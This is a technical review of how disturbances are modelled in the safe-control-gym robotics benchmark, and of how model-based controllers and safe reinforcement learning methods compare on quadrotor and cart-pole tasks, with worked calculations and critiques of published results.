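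Noise can also leave a safety filter with no permitted action. If a gust carries the drone just past a limit, there may be no thrust that brings it back within one step. *Safety Filtering While Training* softens the filter's state constraints to $c(x) \le s$, with $s \ge 0$, and adds a penalty that grows with $s$. The filter can then always return an action, but it no longer guarantees that the drone stays within the original limit.

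### Where each disturbance enters

With every disturbance switched on, the 1D quadrotor obeys

$$\ddot z = \frac{T + d_a + F_{\text{ext}}}{\bar m + \delta_m} - g, \qquad y = x + n, \qquad x_0 = \bar x_0 + \delta_0.$$

The random initial state $\delta_0$ shifts the starting height and speed. A good controller removes this error within a few seconds, so it mostly affects the beginning of an episode. On the cart-pole, a large enough initial tilt can make recovery impossible, because the available force may be too small to bring the cart back under the pole.

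The random parameter $\delta_m$ changes the mass in the denominator. This alters the drone's weight and its response to every command, since the same extra thrust accelerates a heavier drone less. The suite can also vary the 2D quadrotor's moment of inertia and the cart-pole's cart mass, pole mass and pole length.

The action disturbance $d_a$ is an error in the executed thrust. It can be white noise, a step (a constant error that switches on and stays) or an impulse (a brief error). Glossop's impulses last two time steps, whereas Wan and colleagues' last 80 before they decay, long enough to act much like a step disturbance.

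The observation disturbance $n$ takes the same three forms but changes only the reading $y$.

The external force $F_{\text{ext}}$ simulates wind and other aerodynamic effects, or comes from a trained adversary. On the 1D quadrotor, an upward push of 0.1 newtons has the same effect as 0.1 newtons of extra thrust, so testing both adds little.

In Glossop's cart-pole tests, the action disturbance pushes the cart and the external force taps the top of the pole, and their effects are very different. From the equations of motion, a horizontal force at the top of an upright pole gives it $2(m_c+m_p)/m_p - 1$ times the angular acceleration that the same force on the cart would, in the opposite direction. If the pole has a tenth of the cart's mass, that factor is 21. Glossop adjusted the disturbance ranges by hand until the controllers failed, and illustrated white noise with standard deviations of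 up to 1 newton at the pole and 4 newtons at the cart.

The disturbances also differ in what information a controller needs to handle them. Toussaint and Hönig show how additive noise becomes a transition probability, the form RL uses to describe physics. If $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k\Delta t + w_k$ and $w_k$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the next position is normally distributed around $x_k + u_k\Delta t$ with the same standard deviation. White noise in the thrust or the wind fits this description, and the current state contains everything relevant to the next action. A hidden mass doesn't fit it, because two drones with the same height and speed but different masses respond differently to the same thrust. A controller can tell them apart only by using a record of their earlier responses. Memory is also useful when a sensor is noisy, because past readings help to correct the latest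 one.

### When the numbers change, and how to repeat them

| Disturbance | Applies to | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial state | Starting position, angle and speeds | At the start of an episode |
| Random parameters | Mass, inertia or pole length | At the start of an episode |
| White noise | Action, observation or external force | At every step |
| Step | Action, observation or external force | Switches on once and stays on |
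| Impulse | Action, observation or external force | Switches on, then off after a set time |

A configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format, sets the task, the constraints and the disturbances. In an exercise by Toussaint and Hönig, for example, students edit the constraints in this file to confine the 2D quadrotor to horizontal positions between −1 and 2. Another researcher can repeat a test by loading the same file.

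The seed determines which numbers are drawn from the distributions set in the file. A copy of the suite's documentation on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, for a version with gates and obstacles, describes a setting called `reseed_on_reset`. Randomised gates and obstacles change position between episodes unless this setting is on, in which case every episode starts from the same seed and repeats the same positions. If an experimenter used such a setting with a random mass, the drone would have the same mass in every test episode.

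Comparisons between controllers can be less fair if the random number generator is not reseeded for each episode. Suppose two controllers start with the same seed, and one crashes halfway through its first episode. It has used fewer random numbers than the other, so its second episode may have different noise and a different mass. Giving each episode its own numbered seed varies the conditions between episodes while ensuring that every controller faces the same set.

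Some tests contain no randomness. Glossop trained controllers from random initial states but tested them from a single one, with 25 runs per setting. Her step disturbance always began two time steps into the episode. Unless the policy chooses actions at random, all 25 runs with a disturbance of a given size would be identical.

### A drop test for the 1D quadrotor

An open-loop test, in which the controller does not use sensor readings, shows the effect of each disturbance without feedback altering it. For example, the earlier drone that is 10% heavier than its nominal mass $\bar m$ accelerates downwards at $g/11 \approx 0.89$ m/s² if it receives only the nominal hover thrust. It falls $\tfrac12 \times 0.89\,t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, or 0.45 metres in the first second.

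Now give the drone its nominal mass and add white noise to the thrust, so that the acceleration error has the same size, a standard deviation of $a = 0.89$ m/s². At 50 control steps per second, each error lasts $\Delta t = 0.02$ seconds before a new draw replaces it. An early error has more time to move the drone than a late one, and adding up the independent contributions gives a spread in position of

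$$\sigma_z(t) \approx a\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\; t^3}{3}}.$$

After one second, this is 0.07 metres, about a sixth of the drop caused by the wrong mass.

| Disturbance, without feedback | Position error after 1 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mass 10% too high | 0.45 m | 11 m |
| White noise of the same size in the thrust | 0.07 m (standard deviation) | 0.8 m |
| Impulse of the same size, two steps long | 0.035 m | 0.18 m |
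| Initial speed wrong by 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Any error in the observation | 0 | 0 |

The formula for white noise contains $\Delta t$, so the effect of a given standard deviation depends on how often the noise changes. If the simulator drew new noise at every physics step, 1,000 times a second, the spread after one second would be 0.016 metres instead of 0.07. Two studies can therefore both report "thrust noise of 0.1 newtons" and test disturbances of very different severity. The same problem arises within a study if its controllers run at different frequencies and the noise changes only when a new command arrives.

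### How feedback turns sensor noise into thrust noise

With feedback, the controller adjusts the thrust according to its readings of height, $y_z$, and speed, $y_v$:

$$T = \bar m\left[g + k_p(z^{\text{ref}} - y_z) - k_d\,y_v\right].$$

With the gains from the LQR example, $k_p = 16$ and $k_d = 8$, the overweight drone settles $0.1g/k_p$, or 6 centimetres, below its target instead of falling indefinitely.

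However, sensor noise now affects the rotors' thrust. Suppose both readings have white noise, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in height and 5 centimetres per second in speed. The height noise changes the commanded acceleration by $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$ m/s² and the speed noise changes it by $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ m/s². Since the two are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.89$ m/s², the same size as the thrust noise in the drop test. Sensor noise alone therefore makes the thrust vary by about 9% from one step to the next.

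At 50 steps per second, the drone's true height varies with a standard deviation of only 8 millimetres, because each false command is too brief to move it far before the next one, which is equally likely to push it the other way. White noise on the observation can therefore have a small effect on tracking error but a large effect on control effort. The $R$ term of the quadratic cost measures that effort, while an exponentiated reward based on position does not.

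By contrast, if a step on the observation makes the height reading permanently 5 centimetres too high, the controller holds the drone 5 centimetres too low, while the rotors behave normally. This error is more than six times the 8 millimetres caused by white noise of the same size.

The suite's noise is also easier to handle than that of many real sensors, because the controller receives a separate speed reading. A controller with only height readings would have to estimate speed from the change between them. If two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart have independent errors of 5 centimetres, the speed error is 3.5 m/s. Multiplying this by $k_d = 8$ gives an acceleration error of 28 m/s², almost three times gravity.

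Engineers usually put an estimator, such as a Kalman filter, between the sensors and the controller. It combines a model's prediction with each new reading, so one bad reading has less influence. Glossop concludes that many RL controllers would benefit from an estimator. An estimator reduces white noise well, but it can't detect a constant offset unless it has another source of information about the same quantity.

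### One noise size, four different units

The 2D quadrotor's readings come in four different units, and the controller multiplies each by a different gain. Noise with the same standard deviation of 0.05 on every reading therefore disturbs the drone more through some readings than others.

To move sideways, a typical controller first computes the tilt it needs from the position and speed errors, then turns the drone towards that tilt. Suppose the position loop again uses 16 and 8, and the faster tilt loop uses gains of 400 on angle and 40 on turning rate. A position error of 0.05 metres asks for 0.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which requires a tilt of $0.8/g = 0.08$ radians, which in turn commands an angular acceleration of 33 rad/s². The same calculation for the other readings gives:

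| Reading | Error of 0.05 means | Angular acceleration it commands |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 5 cm | 33 rad/s² |
| Horizontal speed | 5 cm/s | 16 rad/s² |
| Tilt | 2.9° | 20 rad/s² |
| Turning rate | 2.9°/s | 2 rad/s² |

The same noise setting produces effects that differ by a factor of 16. The ranking would change with other gains, so a test that uses one noise size for every reading may favour a controller that relies on a reading whose noise happens to be small for its unit. Setting each noise size from the accuracy of a real sensor would avoid this.

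Setting a separate noise size for each variable makes it possible to assign the sizes in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues list the cart-pole's state as position, speed, angle and turning rate, but Glossop lists the units of the observation noise as metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Anyone who copied four noise sizes from one order into the other would swap the noise for the speed and the angle, and the simulation would run without any warning.

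### Noise on a moving target

In stabilisation, the drone stays close to one state, and each disturbance has roughly the same effect throughout the episode. If both rotor pairs of a level 2D quadrotor produce equal extra thrust, the drone only rises. A wrong moment of inertia doesn't affect the equilibrium, because staying level requires no rotation.

Both errors matter more in tracking. A drone that flies a vertical circle with a radius of 1 metre every 5 seconds has to tilt by up to 9 degrees, and at that angle about 16% of the extra thrust pushes it sideways. It also has to keep changing its tilt, so a wrong moment of inertia makes it turn too slowly or too quickly.

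A wrong mass is also harder to correct on the circle than in a hover. In a hover, it causes a constant shortage of thrust, which a controller can remove completely by adding 10% to the hover thrust. On the circle, the drone must also accelerate at 1.6 m/s² towards the centre, in a direction that keeps changing. The correction learned in the hover leaves an eleventh of this acceleration missing, an error of 0.14 m/s² that rotates with the drone. Flying the circle twice as fast makes this error four times as large.

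The effect of a random initial state depends on which waypoint the path starts from. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the drone starts with the waypoint nearest to its initial position, which removes part of the initial error. With a fixed starting waypoint, a drone that begins on the far side of the circle would first have to catch up. The drone in this study also observes only the next waypoint, so it can't prepare for a turn further ahead. An MPC controller with the whole reference can start tilting the drone before the turn, which may help it compensate for a disturbance.

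The two kinds of task differ most in how close the drone comes to its safety limits. A drone that hovers at 1 metre between limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres has half a metre to spare on each side. That is more than 60 times the 8-millimetre spread in the feedback example, so white noise of that size will practically never push the drone over a limit. A tracking task can lead the drone up to the limit, and Yuan and colleagues include one whose path extends beyond the constraints, so perfect tracking would violate them. In that task, the best a controller can do is follow the limit for part of the way.

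If it aims exactly at the limit, the same 8 millimetres of spread put it past the limit about half the time. Aiming 16 millimetres inside reduces this to about 2% of steps but slightly increases the tracking error. Designing a controller without noise gives no reason to include that margin, and a stabilisation test in the middle of the permitted range would not show that the margin is missing.

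## How do model-based controllers and reinforcement learning compare under disturbance?

In 2022, Yuan and colleagues used safe-control-gym to compare model-based and reinforcement learning controllers on cart-pole stabilisation and 2D quadrotor tracking. LQR used a model with either the true parameters or parameters "overestimated by 150%", which literally means 2.5 times the true values but could mean 1.5 times. GP-MPC started from the same wrong model and learned to correct it from data. PPO and SAC received no model but trained on the true system, so the wrong parameters put only the model-based controllers at a disadvantage.

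### Tracking error and training data

All of these controllers kept the pole up and flew the quadrotor round a circle with a radius of 1 metre. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC's motion closely matched that of LQR with the true parameters, so the data had largely compensated for the errors in its model. On the circle, LQR made relatively large errors because its linear model is accurate only near hover. For example, a drone that tilts by 20 degrees at hover thrust loses 6% of its lift and accelerates downwards at 0.6 m/s², an effect the linear model leaves out. PPO and SAC oscillated slowly around the path. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the oscillation may come from random training data and the lack of explicit planning.

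GP-MPC reached its lowest root-mean-squared error (RMSE) with about a tenth of the simulated experience, measured in seconds, that RL needed, or less. Once trained, PPO and SAC performed about as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole, and PPO could match it on the quadrotor. The controllers therefore differed much more in how much experience they needed than in their final error. The cart-pole comparison is rough because its RMSE covers the full state, so an error of 0.1 metres counts the same as one of 0.1 radians (almost six degrees).

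Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as the RL agents did after about 1,000 seconds of experience. The suite simulates 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so it can generate that much data in under two minutes. On a real drone, collecting the same data would take about 17 minutes of flight with a poorly trained controller.

### Time in violation

Yuan and colleagues also measured the fraction of time that controllers violated the cart-pole's constraints. Here they added two safety methods. One of these, the safety layer, is a safety filter for PPO. It uses a neural network to learn a linear approximation of how actions affect the constraints, so it needs no prior model of the physics.

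The other method uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A CBF filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

so the system has to slow down as it approaches the limit. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot may approach at 1 m/s from half a metre away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 5 centimetres. A wrong model gives a wrong value for $\dot h$, so the learning-based version trains a neural network to correct it.

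GP-MPC and the learning-based CBF, which both started from the wrong model, needed far less data to minimise constraint violations than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three spent a similar fraction of time in violation. PPO alone also improved but never matched GP-MPC or the CBF.

The quadrotor task whose path extends beyond the constraints was harder. Linear MPC violated the constraints even though they were part of its optimisation, because it predicted the drone's motion with the wrong parameters. GP-MPC met the constraints by giving up some tracking accuracy. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations, but struggled to track the path while fully satisfying the constraints.

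### Pole length and input noise

Only one of the 2022 tests disturbed the system itself. In it, Yuan and colleagues changed the pole's length or added white noise to the force on the cart during cart-pole stabilisation. They tested LQR, GP-MPC, PPO, a version of PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries that disturb its inputs.

Changes in pole length appeared to affect LQR and GP-MPC less than the RL policies. Training with random lengths made PPO more robust. RAP withstood input noise, as expected from its training, but was less robust to parameter mismatch. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model may help a controller generalise across similar systems.

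The LQR equations show how little a wrong parameter can matter. For the vertical drone with nominal mass $\bar m$, let $q_z$ and $q_v$ again be the weights on height and speed, and let $R$ be the weight on thrust. The gains from height error and speed error to thrust are

$$K_z = \sqrt{q_z/R}, \qquad K_v = \sqrt{q_v/R + 2\bar m K_z}.$$

The height gain does not depend on mass. If the nominal mass is 2.5 times the true mass, the speed gain rises by at most 58%, which only adds damping.

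Another reason cart-pole stabilisation is forgiving is that an upright pole needs no force, whatever its length or mass. A wrong parameter therefore does not cause the constant error that a wrong mass causes in a hovering quadrotor, so the pole-length result may overstate how well LQR would tolerate a wrong parameter on a quadrotor.

The ranking under input noise is unclear. Yuan and colleagues write that LQR and GP-MPC are "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP, which literally means that they coped at least as well. But "no more resilient" would fit the context better, because the sentence begins with "However", follows a passage on the strengths of model-based control, and comes before an explanation of why GP-MPC may have done badly. Neither reading gives model-based control a clear advantage, and the paper plots these results without giving numbers in the text.

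There is also no obvious reason to expect a model-based controller to do better against white noise, because no model can predict it and speed of response matters more than knowledge of the physics. GP-MPC ran at a lower control frequency to save computation, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that this let input noise accumulate. If the noise changes only when a new command arrives, running at a quarter of the frequency doubles the spread in position for noise of the same standard deviation, according to the formula from the drop test. The test therefore can't separate the quality of GP-MPC's decisions from the effect of its lower control frequency.

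### What is the prior model worth?

The controllers in the 2022 study had very different information before and during training:

| Controller | Knowledge of the physics at the start | Source of learning |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | Equations with true or wrong parameters | None |
| GP-MPC, learning-based CBF | Equations with wrong parameters | Data on the model's errors |
| PPO, SAC | None | The true system |
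| PPO with a safety layer | None | The true system and data on the constraints |
| PPO with random pole lengths | None | Many versions of the system |
| RAP | None | The system under adversarial input disturbances |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the data advantage of GP-MPC largely to "knowing a reasonable *a priori* model". Before any training, GP-MPC performed about as well as RL did after 1,000 seconds of experience, which gives a rough measure of the combined benefit of its prior knowledge and its ability to plan.

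That prior knowledge was also better than the 150% parameter error suggests, because the equations had the right form and the controller was given the cost function and constraints as formulas. PPO had to learn from rewards alone that a push to the right tips the pole to the left.

A fairer test would give PPO the same information as GP-MPC. PPO could train first in a simulator with the wrong parameters and then on the true system, counting only the data from the true system. If PPO still needed ten times as much data as GP-MPC, the difference would come from the method, whereas needing about the same amount would mean that the original difference came from the model. The 2022 comparison does not include a PPO agent trained this way.

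Tuning is another reason for caution. Yuan and colleagues aimed to show that such comparisons are possible with careful tuning, but left optimal tuning out of scope. They note that larger batches of data made PPO's training more stable, especially on the quadrotor, so better settings might reduce the tenfold gap in data.

### Giving the model to the RL agent

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) used a model only to check whether RL agents' actions were safe. They first computed a set of states from which some action can always keep the system inside the set, for any disturbance up to an assumed bound. During training, a safety check computed every state that a proposed action could lead to in the next step.

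If the inequalities $Cs \le q$ describe the safe set, and the possible next states have centre $c$ and a spread given by the matrix $G$, the action passes when

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q.$$

The term $|CG|\,\mathbf{1}$ is the furthest that the disturbance can push the system towards each boundary. For example, if the height limit is 1.5 metres and the disturbance can add up to 3 centimetres, an action passes only if its predicted height is at most 1.47 metres.

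Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to use this check. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. If thrusts between 0.9 and 1.1 newtons are safe and the agent proposes 1.3, replacement might return 0.95, while projection returns 1.1. With masking, the agent could only have chosen a thrust between 0.9 and 1.1.

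The paper tested each method with five RL algorithms and ten seeds per algorithm, on an inverted pendulum and a 2D quadrotor that had to hover. Random, bounded horizontal and vertical accelerations disturbed the quadrotor. The paper also mentions disturbances on the pendulum, but the pendulum's equation has no disturbance term and a table lists it as deterministic, so the quadrotor results are better evidence.

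Ordinary RL agents violated the constraints during training, even after their rewards had levelled off, while agents protected by action replacement, projection or masking never did. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking on the quadrotor and changed fewer actions than projection. Projection tends to leave the system on the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation without a solution. Adding a fixed penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and raised their rewards above the average of the unprotected agents.

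These results support the view that much of the advantage in 2022 came from the model. The RL agents with a safety check earned more reward at the start of training than those without one, and converged at a similar speed or faster. But Krasowski and colleagues did not compare them with LQR or MPC, and the test disturbances came from the same bounded set that the safety check assumed. Their quadrotor is also easier to fly than the one in safe-control-gym, because the agent commands total thrust and a tilt input of up to 15 degrees, and the equations contain terms that return the drone to level without any action from the agent.

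### A safety filter inside training

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) improved on this use of a model in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, although they tested their method without disturbances. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy to bring the robot quickly and safely to a small region around an equilibrium, where a linear controller can provably keep it. It then trains a second policy for the task. A projection layer changes each of this policy's actions to the nearest one that still lets the robot return safely to that region.

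Both of Yun and colleagues' tasks resemble the 2022 task in which the path extends beyond the constraints. In one, a wheeled robot tracks a sine wave that swings 2.5 metres to each side, in a lane that allows only 1.8 metres. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state components tracks a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres, under a ceiling at 3 metres. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method.

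| Method | Model used for safety | Lane error | Safe episodes | Loop error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | Exact | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | Exact | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | Exact | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC, large penalty for violations | None | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
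| SAC, small penalty | None | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | None | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | None | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The errors are the RMSE of the sideways position in the lane and of the full position on the loop, averaged over the middle half of the ten seeds. A safe robot cannot reach zero error in the lane because the sine wave it tracks goes outside the lane. The lowest error it could reach is 0.35 metres, by matching the wave inside the lane and running along the edge for the rest. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is 0.18 metres above that minimum.

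In 2022, PPO with a safety layer had difficulty combining tracking and safety on this kind of task. PS2-RL achieved both, which shows that the difficulty is not inherent to RL. However, PS2-RL had a great advantage over the safety layer because it used an exact model of the dynamics.

However, using a model did not by itself ensure good performance. SAC with a large penalty used no model for safety, yet it tracked the loop more closely than shielding or CBF-RL. About ten of its 10,000 quadrotor episodes were unsafe, and the worst passed the ceiling by only 4 millimetres. CBF-RL did badly on the quadrotor partly because its safety condition could adjust only the thrust, not the drone's turning rate.

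Model predictive shielding, a form of action replacement, tracked less accurately than the projection-based PS2-RL on both tasks. This also conflicts with the earlier preference for replacement over projection, but the two methods were trained differently. The shielded policy trained without its shield, while PS2-RL trained with its projection layer and accounted for the corrections when it updated the policy. When Yun and colleagues added the layer to the quadrotor policy only after training, every episode was still safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse. Training with the filter may therefore matter more than the choice between replacement and projection.

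The safety guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics to future work. Even a small disturbance could break the guarantee. Suppose a drone rises at 3 m/s and can brake only by cutting its thrust. It needs 46 centimetres to stop, so a filter with an exact model may let it reach that speed 46 centimetres below the ceiling. If an unexpected updraught adds 1 m/s² of upward acceleration, the drone needs 51 centimetres to stop and passes the ceiling by 5 centimetres.

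### Learning how wrong the model is

SafeCARL is a model-based RL method that starts with an inaccurate model and adds a safety margin to account for the model's errors. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a cart-pole and a 3D quadrotor. On the cart-pole, the nominal cart mass was 50% too high, the pole mass 50% too low and the pole length 20% too low. The quadrotor's nominal mass was 0.8 instead of 1.0, and its simulated wind varied with position. Both systems also had small random noise in their motion.

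SafeCARL learns the difference between the nominal model's prediction and the observed motion as a function of both state and action. The action matters when the nominal mass is wrong, because the resulting error grows with thrust and a correction based on the state alone could not represent it. At the thrust that makes the real quadrotor hover, for example, the nominal model predicts an upward acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² instead of zero.

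A planner then proposes an action, and a CBF filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) + S.$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$ and no margin $S$, the system could use up at most 70% of its remaining distance from the limit, as measured by $h$, in one step. SafeCARL sets $S$ from the errors in its recent predictions, so that about 98% of them should be smaller than the margin. Zhou and colleagues ran each method 100 times and counted a run as safe only if the system stayed within its limits in every training episode:

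| Method | Safe runs, cart-pole | Safe runs, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| LC³, a model-based method without a safety constraint | 0% | 0% |
| SafeCARL without the margin | 19% | 0% |
| SafeCARL | 100% | 98% |

Without the margin, most violations were small. On the cart-pole, the lowest value of $h$ averaged −0.013, which for a cart at rest means 1.6 centimetres past the 2.5-metre limit. For LC³ it averaged −1.69, or about 1.6 metres past the limit.

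These results agree with the 2022 finding that a controller can quickly learn to correct a wrong model. On the cart-pole, the learned model without a safety constraint earned about as much reward as a planner with the true dynamics, and learning converged in about ten episodes. But a good learned model does not by itself keep a system safe, since a filter that treated the model's predictions as exact failed in most runs. GP-MPC's wider margins under uncertainty help protect it from this kind of failure.

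Zhou and colleagues point out that the 100% and 98% are consistent with their permitted failure probability of 2%. But that probability applies to each time step, while the results are percentages of whole runs. If each step had an independent 2% chance of failure, fewer than 2% of runs would get through 200 steps without a failure. SafeCARL therefore did much better than its guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not explain the result.

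The disturbances also suited a method that learns a model. The errors in mass stayed fixed, and the wind was the same each time the drone returned to a given place, so past data helped predict both. The random part of the disturbances had a standard deviation of only 0.001 per step.

Zhou and colleagues compared SafeCARL only with other model-based methods, so their results cannot show whether model-free RL still needs ten times as much data. Yun and colleagues included model-free agents but tested them without any disturbance. Neither group repeated the 2022 tests of pole length and input noise, so the finding that LQR and GP-MPC are more robust to a wrong pole length still comes from one task with limited tuning.

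## What does an average return under noise tell you, and what does it hide?

Average return is the usual main measure of a learned controller's performance under noise. It combines hundreds of simulated runs into one number, so two controllers can have the same average even if one stays within its limits and the other spends most of its time outside them. This happened in the tests of Fuz-RL, a safe RL method that Wan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 and posted in full in February 2026. They used the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor from safe-control-gym, each in a stabilisation and a tracking task, and disturbed the observations, actions or dynamics.

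### Fuz-RL's value estimates

Algorithms such as PPO train a second neural network to estimate the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onward. Fuz-RL makes these estimates more cautious. It adds ten or fifteen levels of noise to copies of each state, estimates the value at each level, and combines the estimates with a formula that gives more weight to the lower ones. It does the same for expected cost, but gives more weight to the higher estimates. Because only the estimates change, researchers can add Fuz-RL to an existing safe RL algorithm.

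Suppose a state has a value of 100 under mild noise and 60 under strong noise, and a network gives each noise level a weight of 0.3. The formula that combines the two values, a Choquet integral, counts the 60 that they share in full. It then multiplies the additional 40, which applies only under mild noise, by that level's weight. The result is 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72, lower than the plain average of 80.

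This caution requires weights that sum to less than 1. According to the paper's method description, the network produces them with a softmax function, whose outputs always sum to 1. Two equal weights would then be 0.5 each, and the result would be 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80, the plain average. But the paper's proof refers to a sigmoid function, whose outputs need not sum to 1. If the code uses the softmax, Fuz-RL takes an ordinary weighted average over noisy states, and any benefit comes from that averaging. The study does not include a baseline that averages over the same noisy states with equal weights, which would show how much the learned weights add.

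### The test protocol

Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three safe RL algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL) is PPO with a penalty for violating the constraint. Conservative Update Policy (CUP) first improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards the constraint. CPPO limits how low the average of the worst returns can fall. Besides these three algorithms with and without Fuz-RL, the seventh method is RAMU, an earlier robust safe RL method that gives extra weight to unfavourable versions of the dynamics.

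The observation-uncertainty experiments added noise $\varepsilon\cdot\mathcal N(0,I)$ to the readings, with an independent standard normal draw for each reading, multiplied by $\varepsilon$. They used 21 values of $\varepsilon$, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

For action uncertainty, they pushed the system with

$$d_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 20 \\ \varepsilon M & 20 \le t \le 100 \\ \varepsilon M\,(0.9)^{\,t-100} & t > 100 \end{cases}$$

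where $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The push therefore has a size of up to 1, starts at step 20, lasts for 80 steps and then halves about every seven steps. Cart-pole episodes last 150 steps and quadrotor episodes 250, so the push is at full strength for about half of a cart-pole episode but only a third of a quadrotor episode.

For dynamics uncertainty, they added normally distributed noise to the pole's length and mass, or to the quadrotor's mass and moment of inertia, and varied $\varepsilon$ as they did for the observations.

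The paper's appendix gives standard deviations of up to 0.1, rather than 1, for both kinds of normal noise, and the quadrotor results fit this smaller range better. With a standard deviation of 1, the tilt reading would typically be off by 57 degrees and the height reading by a metre, which is the full width of the permitted band from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. With errors that large, it is hard to see how PPOL could have earned its return of 218 in quadrotor tracking, which is more than it earned under dynamics uncertainty.

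The dynamics setting is unclear even with the smaller range. If a drone weighs 30 grams and the noise in its mass has a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms, 38% of draws give a negative mass. The code presumably scales the noise to the nominal value, which would make the standard deviation 10% of the mass. "White noise" also normally means a new draw at every step, but safe-control-gym draws random parameters once per episode.

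Wan and colleagues define average risk as "the proportion of constraint violations", which could mean the share of time steps that violate the constraint or the share of episodes with any violation. The reported standard deviation of 0.04 suggests the share of time steps, because a risk of 0.77 would have a standard deviation of 0.42 across episodes if each episode counted as either 0 or 1.

Each result is a mean ± standard deviation over 10 episodes with each of 10 seeds. The ± therefore shows how much individual results vary, rather than the margin of error for the mean, which also depends on the number of seeds. The table gives one figure for each kind of uncertainty, although the tests covered many noise sizes. This figure is presumably an average over the noise sizes, but the paper doesn't state whether it is, or whether the ± includes the differences between them.

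### The results

Each cell gives average return, then average risk:

| Task | Uncertainty | PPOL | CUP | CPPO | RAMU | Fuz-PPOL | Fuz-CUP | Fuz-CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole stabilisation | Observation | 45 / 0.40 | 32 / 0.29 | 41 / 0.47 | 35 / 0.49 | 47 / 0.34 | 40 / 0.26 | 59 / 0.32 |
| | Action | 99 / 0.27 | 42 / 0.30 | 76 / 0.36 | 86 / 0.28 | 102 / 0.24 | 87 / 0.23 | 98 / 0.26 |
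| | Dynamics | 87 / 0.27 | 50 / 0.30 | 77 / 0.31 | 86 / 0.20 | 93 / 0.22 | 74 / 0.25 | 82 / 0.28 |
| Cart-pole tracking | Observation | 70 / 0.35 | 59 / 0.28 | 87 / 0.42 | 67 / 0.22 | 91 / 0.38 | 61 / 0.24 | 93 / 0.31 |
| | Action | 95 / 0.18 | 73 / 0.20 | 113 / 0.26 | 70 / 0.18 | 120 / 0.18 | 106 / 0.18 | 107 / 0.21 |
| | Dynamics | 91 / 0.21 | 77 / 0.18 | 106 / 0.32 | 79 / 0.14 | 112 / 0.22 | 100 / 0.14 | 107 / 0.23 |
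| Quadrotor stabilisation | Observation | 164 / 0.13 | 139 / 0.05 | 131 / 0.09 | 146 / 0.06 | 161 / 0.07 | 142 / 0.05 | 156 / 0.07 |
| | Action | 58 / 0.52 | 58 / 0.56 | 54 / 0.36 | 28 / 0.59 | 67 / 0.43 | 94 / 0.39 | 87 / 0.33 |
| | Dynamics | 142 / 0.28 | 117 / 0.14 | 117 / 0.17 | 120 / 0.17 | 156 / 0.13 | 139 / 0.14 | 130 / 0.09 |
| Quadrotor tracking | Observation | 218 / 0.48 | 151 / 0.04 | 152 / 0.77 | 176 / 0.05 | 200 / 0.28 | 175 / 0.04 | 168 / 0.47 |
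| | Action | 104 / 0.81 | 67 / 0.37 | 76 / 0.72 | 61 / 0.53 | 99 / 0.64 | 112 / 0.33 | 79 / 0.67 |
| | Dynamics | 203 / 0.58 | 152 / 0.12 | 124 / 0.73 | 123 / 0.31 | 194 / 0.38 | 168 / 0.12 | 151 / 0.59 |

The table allows 36 comparisons between an algorithm and its Fuz-RL version. The Fuz-RL version has a higher return in 31 of them. Its risk is lower in 29, the same in five and higher in two. It is better on both measures in 24, so the gain is fairly consistent, although many of the differences are small compared with the ± values.

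The Fuz-RL versions have a higher return than RAMU in 30 of 36 comparisons but a lower risk in only 16, with three ties. Wan and colleagues' claim that Fuz-RL outperforms RAMU in every task with action uncertainty is true of return, but in quadrotor tracking Fuz-PPOL and Fuz-CPPO both violated the constraint more often than RAMU.

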